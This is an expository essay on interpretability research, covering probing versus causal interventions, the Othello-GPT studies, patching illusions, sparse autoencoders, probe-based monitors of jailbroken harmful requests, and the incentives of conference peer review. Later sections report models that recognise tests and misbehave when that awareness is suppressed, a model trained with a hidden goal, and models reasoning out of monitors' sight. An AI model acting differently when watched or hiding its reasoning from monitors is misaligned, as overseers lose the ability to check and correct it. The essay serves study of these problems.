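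They probed the same network for comparison. One step of the algorithm computes the relation between the object phrases of the two sentences. Probes detected this relation at nearly every location, and subtracting the score on a control task, as Hewitt and Liang had recommended, made little difference. Interchange interventions showed that only a few locations held the relation in a form that affected the answer.

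### Erasing a property and measuring the damage

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the information a probe can find in a model and the information the model uses. They erased a property from BERT's activations and counted how many words BERT could still predict.

To erase a property, they trained a linear probe, removed all variation along the directions in the activations that it relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Because removing anything from the activations might hurt the model, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

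The table shows their results for the last layer. Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. The accuracy is high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Guessing the most common label (%) | Words correct after erasing the property (%) | Words correct after erasing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
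| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Parts of speech matter to BERT's predictions. Erasing the 12 types lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions. In a version that hid the word from BERT, accuracy dropped mainly on grammatical words. It fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns.

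Phrase boundaries are a counterexample to the usual assumption that a model uses the information a probe finds in it. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from guessing, yet BERT did no worse when this information was removed. The results for grammatical relations are not very informative, because erasing them meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and removing that many random directions harmed its performance almost as much.

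Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure. The rank correlation over the six properties is about −0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. This is weak evidence, because with six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The result also depends on how one scores the probes. A score of 93.5% on named entities is only 7 points better than guessing, while 76% on grammatical relations is 65 points better. Ranking the properties by their gain over guessing raises the correlation with damage to 0.77. The result for phrase boundaries does not depend on this choice, and it better supports the claim that a model can hold information without using it.

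Even that result applies mainly to the last layer. With the word hidden, Elazar and colleagues found that erasing phrase boundaries from some middle layers mattered, so BERT may use the boundaries before the last layer. Probes also didn't reliably show where BERT uses parts of speech. With the word visible, probes identified parts of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer, but erasing that information did the most harm in layer 11 of 12.

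Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that their method removes only what a linear probe can detect, and that it may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for every property except the two with the most directions removed. They still advised caution about causal interpretations of their results.

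### How common causal tests were

Most studies of language models at the time did not include causal tests. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a recurrent network to predict word endings in Basque and then probed it for case, number and part of speech. The probes did well, and on that basis the researchers concluded that the network had learned these generalisations to some degree. Much of the information was present even when the network predicted the wrong ending. An intervention might have shown whether the network was failing to use it.

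Researchers who ran causal tests presented them as a departure from earlier work. *What if This Modified That?* (2021), another study that intervened on syntax, contrasts its causal analysis with much of the earlier work on probes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* dates the first hints of the present wave of causal work to 2017 and 2018, names Giulianelli and colleagues among the examples, and credits Vig and colleagues with popularising it in 2020. It also says that researchers did not often use causal tests to verify the claims of probing studies. Belinkov co-wrote both this survey and the paper by Vig and colleagues, so the survey is partly assessing Belinkov's own work when it gives this credit, but its criticism of probing also applies to Belinkov's own field. Saphra and Wiegreffe are somewhat more favourable about research on individual neurons, in which many studies used interventions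 to check their findings, although few of the methods were causal by design.

The best count of papers using causal interventions covers only research on syntax. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntactic knowledge in Transformer language models. They reported that 19% used interventions and the other 81% were purely observational. Their discussion doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all 337 papers or of the 140 they classed as mechanistic, the group for which they describe recording whether the methods were causal. There would be about 64 causal papers in the first case and about 27, or 8% of the whole collection, in the second.

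Both figures are only approximate for 2018 to 2021. The review includes papers up to July 2025, and the share was probably lower in the early years, when the methods were new. But the review leaves out recurrent networks and topics other than syntax, and its database contains only one of the four studies described above, the one by Elazar and colleagues. Even so, those four are few compared with the field's total output. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis in 2020 alone at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences.

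The complaint that probing studies show only correlation is therefore fair to the ordinary probing paper, but unfair to NLP analysis as a field if it implies that nobody there had noticed. Vig and colleagues took the same point from a 2019 survey by Belinkov and James Glass, published a year before Ravichander and colleagues ran their experiments. All four causal studies appeared before December 2021, when the Circuits researchers at Anthropic published their first work on language models. The study by Giulianelli and colleagues came out before *Zoom In*, which dealt only with images. Two of the remedies, the probe-guided correction and the first interchange interventions, appeared at BlackboxNLP, the field's own workshop.

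Research practice changed more slowly than the methods. Graichen and colleagues found that probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, and they link the drop to Belinkov's review of probing. Interest in the whole topic also peaked in 2022, so the criticism may explain only part of the decline. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have since drawn on the same remedies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses and lists the erasure method of Elazar and colleagues among the ways to test them.

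## Safety researchers' own probes and causal tests

Mechanistic interpretability researchers train probes too, and much of their work has described features by the inputs that activate them, which also relies on correlation. Some of their interventions showed less than they first seemed to. The best place to compare the two groups is a small model that both studied.

### A language model that plays Othello

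Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Every move must trap at least one disc, so a player needs to know where each colour's discs are to know which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small Transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. Its input was only lists of moves, with no description of the board. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

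Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

A good probe score did not show whether the model used its representation of the board, so Li and colleagues ran interventions, citing Belinkov's review of probing as their reason. They picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified that square as a different colour. They did this at every layer from the fourth on, because later layers would otherwise draw on activations that still encoded the old board. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the model's top $N$ predictions, and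 counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

The edit cut the average number of errors in the model's predictions, judged against the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On a second set of 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This is a demanding test because random damage to the activations could easily make the predictions worse, but would be very unlikely to make them match the legal moves of a board that contradicts the game the model was given.

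The researchers worked at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, which were interested in AI safety, provided part of their funding, so even this study had ties to both academia and AI safety.

### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, examined the result in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023). Nanda explicitly made the complaint about correlation, warning that a probe might compute a property itself, and that even a property the model does store might be a leftover or side effect it never uses. This warning did not count against Li and colleagues, who had already run the causal test, and Nanda called their interventions very strong evidence.

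The failure of linear probes bothered Nanda. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability generally expected a model to store each feature as a direction in its activations, which a linear probe should be able to find. If Othello-GPT stored its board another way, reverse engineering would be much harder.

Nanda began with activation patching and noticed neurons that fired on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. The model predicts moves for both players, and it stores whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

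A linear probe cannot recover black and white from that. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal. A linear probe computes

$$w_1 m + w_2 t + b$$

and should give a positive result for black and a negative one for white. The two black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their scores add up to $2b$. The two white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their scores also add up to $2b$. That sum would have to be positive and negative at once.

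Such a probe can still identify empty squares, about 53% of the total, and guess the colour of the rest. It would then be right about 76% of the time, close to the linear probes' accuracy.

Nanda turned the post into a paper with two academics, including Martin Wattenberg, who had also worked on the original study. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The best probe was 99.6% accurate. With the old labels, the best linear probe reached 75.0% and the best non-linear one 98.7%. Their random-network baseline is hard to interpret because it scored 34% to 37%, well below what a probe would get by always predicting "empty". The untrained network in Li and colleagues' study is the better comparison.

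The post's causal evidence was much weaker than the paper's. Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours and tested the interventions on a handful of positions. Some needed a different strength or a different layer before they worked, and Nanda described this as the weakest part of the investigation. For the paper, Nanda and colleagues adopted the test that Li and colleagues had designed, with 1,000 cases. Their edit was a single addition at each layer, where $x$ is the activations, $p$ is the probe's direction for the new state of the square and $\alpha$ sets the strength:

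$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

The table gives the average number of errors per position.

| Change to the board | No edit | Edit with the non-linear probe | Edit with the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

They also explained part of the computation from the weights, which Nanda's 2022 guide had called the gold standard of evidence. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have already used. The direction these heads write is nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 (−1 is exactly opposite). They had no similar explanation of how the model works out the colours.

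The board representation does not explain everything the model does either. From about move 30, Othello-GPT sometimes had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, more often towards the end of the game. Edits to the board still worked on 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the model has more than one way to find legal moves. An intervention can therefore show that a model uses a representation without showing that it uses only that one.

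Other researchers supported the main finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that interventions with a linear representation changed the predicted moves at certain layers, and that the model seemed to start using the board about halfway through. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned similar features of the board. The researchers matched these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. Agreement across models makes a coincidence less likely, but it is not in itself evidence that the models use the features.

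Academics met the causal standard with Othello-GPT before safety researchers did. Nanda and colleagues cited Belinkov when they wrote that probing is "correlational, not causal". Their paper appeared in December 2023 at BlackboxNLP, in proceedings that Belinkov co-edited.

### Features named by the text that activates them

For language models there is no known board to check against, and researchers often do not know which properties to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids having to choose them in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $h$ as a sum:

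$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_k d_k$$

Each $d$ is the direction for one feature, each $f$ is the strength of that feature at the current word, and $b$ is a constant. Features usually far outnumber activations, but training pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at a time.

The features come without names. A researcher, or another language model, reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a description, such as "legal language". To test the description, they check whether it predicts when the feature is active in new text. A probing study works in the opposite order, starting with a property and looking for a direction. Both methods find correlations.

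Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point with a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. From lowest to highest, the steps are association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They put sparse autoencoders and automatic descriptions on the lowest step. They complain that researchers often report such evidence in causal language, and their examples include work from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Probing studies had earlier drawn the same complaint, and researchers at these laboratories had wanted to go beyond such studies.

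One causal check is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue. If the reconstruction leaves out something the model needs, the model's predictions will get worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many papers made the drop in performance look small because they reported it on a linear scale, where the same improvement is much harder to achieve in a good model than in a bad one. Nanda agreed with the general point, but replied that it was difficult to convert the drop into computing power and added that nobody knew how to judge the quality of a sparse autoencoder.

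Another check is to turn a feature up or down and see whether the output changes as its description predicts. A feature that is active whenever the text is about law may have no effect on whether the model writes about law. In a May 2026 note in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic researchers used a feature's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether changing it would steer the model's behaviour.

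The best argument for sparse autoencoders is practical. In the 80,000 Hours interview in which he called himself a convert to probes, Nanda also described an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most teams succeeded, and one that had a sparse autoencoder won easily. The tool can evidently help people find good hypotheses, regardless of how much its labels prove on their own.

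In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward descriptions that are true to the model. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers checked such findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.

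### Interventions that mislead

An intervention can have a real effect and still support a wrong explanation. In the paper that Nanda had credited with activation patching, Kevin Meng and colleagues also edited facts in a model. After they changed it to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. They seemed to have replaced the stored fact.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the edit probably left the old fact in place and overrode it with a much stronger signal for Rome. Later work found that the edited model would answer "Rome" if a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. Nanda also acknowledged a problem with *A Toy Model of Universality*, a paper Nanda had worked on. Its evidence had seemed to confirm its explanation of how a small model worked, but follow-up research found that the explanation was partly wrong.

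Patching can also go wrong when a researcher replaces only one direction in the activations and leaves the others alone. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023. Suppose a layer that processes film reviews holds three numbers, $(a, b, c)$, and the rest of the network computes

$$y = 0 \cdot a + b + c$$

A positive review gives (1, 0, 1), so $y$ is 1. A negative review gives (−1, 0, −1), so $y$ is −1. The output depends only on $c$, because $b$ is always zero and the network doesn't use $a$.

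A researcher now runs the negative review and patches in the value of $a + b$ from the positive one, leaving $a - b$ unchanged. The sum changes from −1 to 1 and the difference stays at −1, so $a$ becomes 0 and $b$ becomes 1. The layer now holds (0, 1, −1), and $y$ rises from −1 to 0. Because the patch restores half of the difference between the two reviews, the direction appears to carry sentiment to the output, even though patching $a$ or $b$ alone would not have changed $y$. The patch uses information from $a$, which has no effect on the output, to change $b$, which does affect the output but which the network never uses to carry sentiment.

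Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues disputed the paper in a 2024 reply. They argued that its definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would consider good, and that the illusions found in real models came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. The arithmetic in the example is not in doubt, but the two sides disagree about how often such illusions occur in practice and what should count as one. Geiger had developed interchange interventions within NLP, and Nanda had done much to popularise patching among safety researchers, so each side had experience with the method.

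Negative results also need care, because if two parts of a network can each produce the answer, removing either one may change nothing even though the network was using it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that found this "hydra effect" in practice. The model's behaviour persisted after the removal of parts that had looked important.

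These problems also affect circuits. In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues developed formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour depends on the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from published research. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in trained Transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

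### Explanations of random networks

The dead salmon in the title of the paper by Méloux and colleagues comes from a 2009 experiment. Neuroscientists put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to respond to the task. Scanners measure thousands of places, and if a researcher runs 10,000 tests on a dead fish, each with a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will give false alarms.

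Méloux and colleagues fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Zhang and Bowman had already shown that probes can extract real information from an untrained network, so the probing result would be a false discovery only if someone concluded that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

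The rest of their argument is more troubling for mechanistic interpretability, because it covers methods meant to improve on probing. They cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders produced apparently meaningful features from random Transformers. In their own earlier work, they found several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour in small models, and plausible circuits even in random ones. They also cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing causal abstraction methods, the family that includes Geiger's, can in general produce explanations of random networks.

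They argue that these failures all occur because the evidence often fits more than one explanation. Correcting for multiple tests, which fixes the problem in the salmon study, would not solve this. If a network stores the same number in two places and either copy is enough to produce the answer, one researcher may show that patching the first copy restores the answer, and another may show the same for the second. Both experiments would be sound, but neither would identify a unique mechanism.

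Their simplest remedy is to apply each method to a copy of the network with random weights and compare the results. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar, and also want researchers to test their explanation against serious alternatives and report how uncertain it is. Othello-GPT passes the random-network test easily, since the non-linear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares on the trained network and about 25% on the untrained one.

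Joshi and colleagues also ask whether a causal result holds on other inputs. If changing certain activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, the experiment shows that effect only for the prompts tested. Those activations may not be the mechanism of refusal, and the change may fail against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. They cite a circuit that proved brittle when the inputs changed, and probes that were accurate even though changing the direction they used did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

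They also say that claims about what would have happened with one particular prompt remain largely unverifiable. This seems too strong for claims about what a specific edit would do, since anyone with the model can rerun the prompt with that edit. It is harder to show that the edit changed only the concept the researcher meant to change.

Safety researchers were right to ask for interventions, but an intervention does not establish a full explanation. Several safety researchers, including Nanda, have themselves documented the limits of interventions.

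### Probes as monitors

By 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was using probes to detect harmful requests, a task in which the probes' main weakness matters less. 80,000 Hours asked about a result in which a probe had detected such requests about 99.9% of the time. The researchers had given a model prompts that asked for things like hate speech or help with cybercrime, with jailbreaks to get past its safeguards. They tested the probe on jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

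The jailbreaks often got the model to help with harmful requests. Even then, its activations still showed that the request was harmful, and only the step from there to a refusal had failed. This makes a probe misleading as an explanation of the model's answer but useful for monitoring, because it can still detect a harmful request when a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing.

Nanda warned that the figure would impress people more than it should. The probe detected a user's harmful request, not harmful intentions in the model, and nobody had yet tried hard to fool it. False alarms are also a problem when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless requests will raise about ten false alarms for every harmful request it catches. Such a monitor can select requests for a closer look but should not block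 them on its own.

The experiment was part of a comparison in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the team's report, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, among Google DeepMind's outputs for the year. Méloux and colleagues cite two further studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders often failed to carry over to new settings or tasks. A probe has an advantage because it trains on labelled examples of the one thing it has to detect, while an autoencoder must spread its features over everything in the activations.

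Probes also add little to the cost of running a model. Nanda pointed out that a monitor which doubled the cost of running Gemini, Google's model, would double the budget Google needs to run it. A linear probe on one layer needs only one multiplication for each activation, while the model makes billions of calculations for every word. *Monitoring concepts*, part of the same 2025 review, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time staff work on cheap monitors for deployed systems.

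Correlation is enough for monitoring as long as new inputs resemble the training data. A monitor only has to score harmful requests higher than harmless ones, whether or not the model uses the direction that produces the score. But it can fail when the inputs change. For example, the probe for tense that was really detecting sentiment would fall from 90% to 50% accuracy on a website where both tenses were equally common in positive and negative reviews, even though the network hadn't changed. The old test data would not have revealed this problem.

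An attacker can cause such a change deliberately by looking for harmful requests that lack whatever the probe has learned to detect. Nanda's team therefore tested on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which is more informative than a high score on familiar ones. A causal test would help show what the probe has learned, but a direction that the model uses on current prompts may still fail as a monitor on future ones.

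Safety researchers also still use causal methods. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction linked to this awareness from the activations, after which the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The team needed an intervention to show that this awareness affected the results, because a probe could have shown only that the model recognised the tests. The 8% figure depends on the assumption that the subtraction removed awareness of the test and little else.

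### The retreat from full explanation

In the same post, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress on them. Earlier that year, Nanda had told 80,000 Hours that the ambition to understand models fully had not worked out very well, but that using their internals for practical purposes had.

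A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together. A complete account had proved difficult, and the team now prioritized research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason was a need for better monitors. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning models write before answering, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and mentions a similar finding from OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. A monitor that reads activations might still catch what the written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations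 into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, describing many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

Some researchers still seek a full explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that the field turned to tools like sparse autoencoders because it misread its early evidence. Researchers had found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata, who worked with Olah on *Zoom In*, now blames most of this on flaws in the design of the early image network and on weak research tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the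 neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, where researchers had previously found almost none. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and wants researchers to return to studying neurons and circuits directly, testing each explanation with experiments.

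## Whether conference review rewards novelty and benchmark scores over understanding

People can make careers of studying one neuron or circuit at a time, as Cammarata wants, only if the work earns academic credit. In 2019 Chris Olah thought the machine learning community made this hard. According to Hubinger, Olah thought researchers in the field improved benchmark scores by trial and error, with little regard for what their models were doing. Olah wanted researchers to improve models by understanding them, and he wanted a large part of the field to just gather information about models, for example by cataloguing the circuits that appear in different networks.

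Researchers would switch to work aimed at understanding only if they could build careers on it. But credit went mainly to conference papers that set a new state of the art or, more rarely, proved a theoretical result, and hiring, promotion and tenure also depended on them. Olah had founded Distill partly to give other kinds of research a recognised outlet.

The wording is Hubinger's, but in the comments Olah called it "a pretty accurate description of my present views". Olah also cited the article *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* as an example of what understanding can achieve. It explained why networks that generate images often leave a checkerboard pattern in them, and how to avoid it. Olah remarked that this success had less to do with a traditional benchmark than with getting models to do what people intend.

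Hubinger's post is about machine learning in general, gives no figures on reviews or hiring, and doesn't criticize the emphasis on novelty. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) made that criticism earlier. It says that nearly every conference's call for papers asks for novel research, but few define "novel", and people mostly take it to mean a new algorithm or model. This can discourage researchers who study how known algorithms behave.

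### From a review form to a decision

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the form that reviewers filled in for NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Reviewers summarised each submission, wrote a main review covering its originality, quality, clarity and significance, and gave it a single rating from 1 to 10. The form had no question about benchmark scores and no rule for weighing the four criteria. Most ratings compared the submission with what NeurIPS usually accepts. A 5 meant just below the acceptance threshold, a 6 just above it, and an 8 the top half of accepted papers.

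Suppose someone submits a sound, clearly written study of how a well-known language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. A reviewer may still object that everyone knew the model could do this, that the methods are standard, and that the result concerns one behaviour of one model. Each of these objections is easy to answer for a paper with a new training method and a record score. Two reviewers could both follow the instructions and still disagree about the study, one giving it a 7 because it is sound and the other a 4 because it is not original.

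These ratings go a long way towards settling the outcome. ICLR publishes its reviews, and Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used them to model the decisions on 28,476 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + 3.37\,m - 0.14\,s$$

Here $p$ is the probability of acceptance, $m$ is the paper's mean rating, $s$ is the standard deviation of its ratings and $\alpha$ is a constant for the year. If you pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the model gives the accepted paper the higher probability about 93% of the time.

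Suppose a paper has four reviews and a 50% chance of acceptance. If one reviewer lowers the rating from 8 to 6, a single step on ICLR's recent scale, the mean falls by half a point and the chance of acceptance drops to about 16%, ignoring the small effect of the spread in ratings. Area chairs also read the reviews, so this doesn't prove that they decide by the average score. But a borderline paper can easily be rejected because one reviewer marked it down for lack of novelty. If all the reviewers do so, it has little chance, since NeurIPS tells reviewers that unanimous assessments are rarely overruled.

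### Reviewers' shortcuts

The NLP researchers Rogers and Augenstein (2020) argue in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* that conferences give reviewers an impossible task. A conference wants the top 25% of its submissions, but there is no correct way to rank a paper with an incomplete evaluation against one with a narrow application. Reviewers also work unpaid, often in their free time, and for both reasons they rely on shortcuts.

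One shortcut reviewers take is to check whether a paper beats the state of the art, which overlooks work that makes a model more efficient or easier to interpret. Reviewers also mark papers down because the method looks too simple, the topic is niche or the approach is not mainstream. Rogers and Augenstein suspect that some reviewers don't ask how good a paper is but answer an easier question, such as whether there are obvious ways to improve it. A study of one behaviour in one model would do badly on that question, because a reviewer can always ask for another behaviour or another model.

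Their list includes a bias *against* new ideas, which complicates the complaint that reviewers reward novelty. A completely new idea is hard to judge because reviewers have no earlier work to compare it with, while a paper with clear predecessors and a table of scores is easier. The two complaints are compatible if reviewers prefer moderate novelty, such as a new variant of a familiar method that improves on a familiar benchmark. Such reviewers would find too little novelty in a study that uses existing methods to explain an existing model, and perhaps too much in an entirely new research programme.

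In 2020, NLP analysis may have benefited from being fashionable. Rogers and Augenstein complain that the field had talked of little but large pretrained Transformers for two years, and mention over 150 studies that analysed or modified BERT. They say reviewers took papers on the current trend as their model of what to accept. If so, a paper that probed BERT had an advantage over one on historical texts, even if the probing paper set no benchmark records.

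EMNLP 2020 created a second tier, *Findings*, for solid work without "high perceived impact". It took 15.5% of submissions, on top of the 22.4% accepted for the main conference. This suggests that sound work often missed the main conference for reasons other than soundness. Rogers and Augenstein feared that hiring and grant committees would always rank *Findings* below the main conference. Their own paper appeared in *Findings*, and they mention that its anonymous reviewers were disappointed to find nothing new in it.

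They say that nearly every hiring and grant committee expects publications at venues with low acceptance rates, which supports Hubinger's point that conference papers are the unit of credit. But they drew on their own experience, blog posts and Twitter conversations, and did not count how often reviewers use each shortcut. They found only four papers in the ACL's archive that studied peer review. Their account is good evidence that the shortcuts exist, but much weaker evidence of how many analysis papers are rejected because of them.

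Some rejected authors may also have explained their work badly. In *How not to complain about peer review*, the computer scientist Ryan Marcus argues that reviewers judge the paper, not the science behind it, and that if three knowledgeable readers all miss the main idea, the paper has failed to communicate it. This is sensible advice for a researcher who has found a new circuit but hasn't explained why it matters. It does not help much when reviewers understand the finding but value it less than a better benchmark score.

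### What highly cited papers emphasise

For machine learning, the most detailed evidence comes from published papers. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine learning conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every sentence that presented a quality of the work as desirable, more than 3,500 in total.

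They found that 96% of the papers emphasised performance, usually by reporting an improvement over earlier work on some dataset. Novelty appeared in 77%, mostly as a new method or theoretical result. Very few papers claimed novelty for applying an existing method in a new area or for a new synthesis of ideas. The papers mentioned the limits of earlier work to make their own look better, but they seldom openly criticised its datasets, methods or goals.

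This fits Olah's description of what the field cares about. The annotation depended partly on judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper expressed, but they agreed much better on how common each value was across the collection. The 96% figure is also high enough that even considerable error would not change the overall finding.

The study is less informative about reviewers, because it includes no rejected papers. If 96% of rejected papers also emphasised performance, reviewers could not have been using that emphasis to choose between papers. Birhane and colleagues reply in effect that authors write to win reviewers over, so their papers show what they expect reviewers to like. That is reasonable, but it is only evidence about authors' expectations. The study also chose papers by citations, which favours those that introduce methods and datasets,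 because other researchers cite them whenever they use them. A paper can also emphasise both performance and understanding, and some in the study justified their work by what it would teach researchers, for instance about the effects of pretraining.

### What conferences tell reviewers

ICLR tells reviewers in its 2026 guide not to reject a paper merely because it falls short of the state of the art. It asks them to consider whether the paper contributes new knowledge of value to the community, which can be empirical, theoretical or useful to practitioners.

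The guide still lists novel findings among a paper's possible strengths. It also reprints two reviews from earlier years as models of good reviewing, both of papers that proposed new reinforcement learning algorithms. The favourable reviewer writes that the work "could be a significant algorithmic contribution". The unfavourable one objects, among many other things, that the standard method did better at the video game Pong. These are fair comments on algorithms, but the guide gives new reviewers no example of how to judge a study that explains an existing model.

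The 2026 guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, which now handles reviewing for the main NLP conferences, call state-of-the-art results "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution". Reviewers who say that a method is not novel must name the earlier work. If their real objection is to the type of paper, the guidelines remind them that reproductions and analyses are in scope and "deserve a fair hearing". The guidelines also tell reviewers not to dismiss results as unsurprising, because many findings seem obvious only in retrospect and some had never been tested before.

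The guidelines resemble the list by Rogers and Augenstein, and ACL added such a list when it adopted rolling review in 2021. EMNLP had already warned reviewers about most of these shortcuts in a 2020 blog post. The current wording is therefore weak evidence of what reviewers were told when Hubinger wrote in 2019, but NLP organisers began addressing the problem soon afterwards.

ACL 2023 replaced the usual overall recommendation with separate scores for soundness and excitement, on the grounds that excitement may reflect a reviewer's own research agenda and sense of what is new. Reviewers could then rate a study as sound even if it didn't interest them. Since February 2025, ACL Rolling Review has asked for both scores and an overall assessment, which can take novelty and impact into account. Novelty still counts, but area chairs can more easily see when a low rating isn't due to errors in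 the paper.

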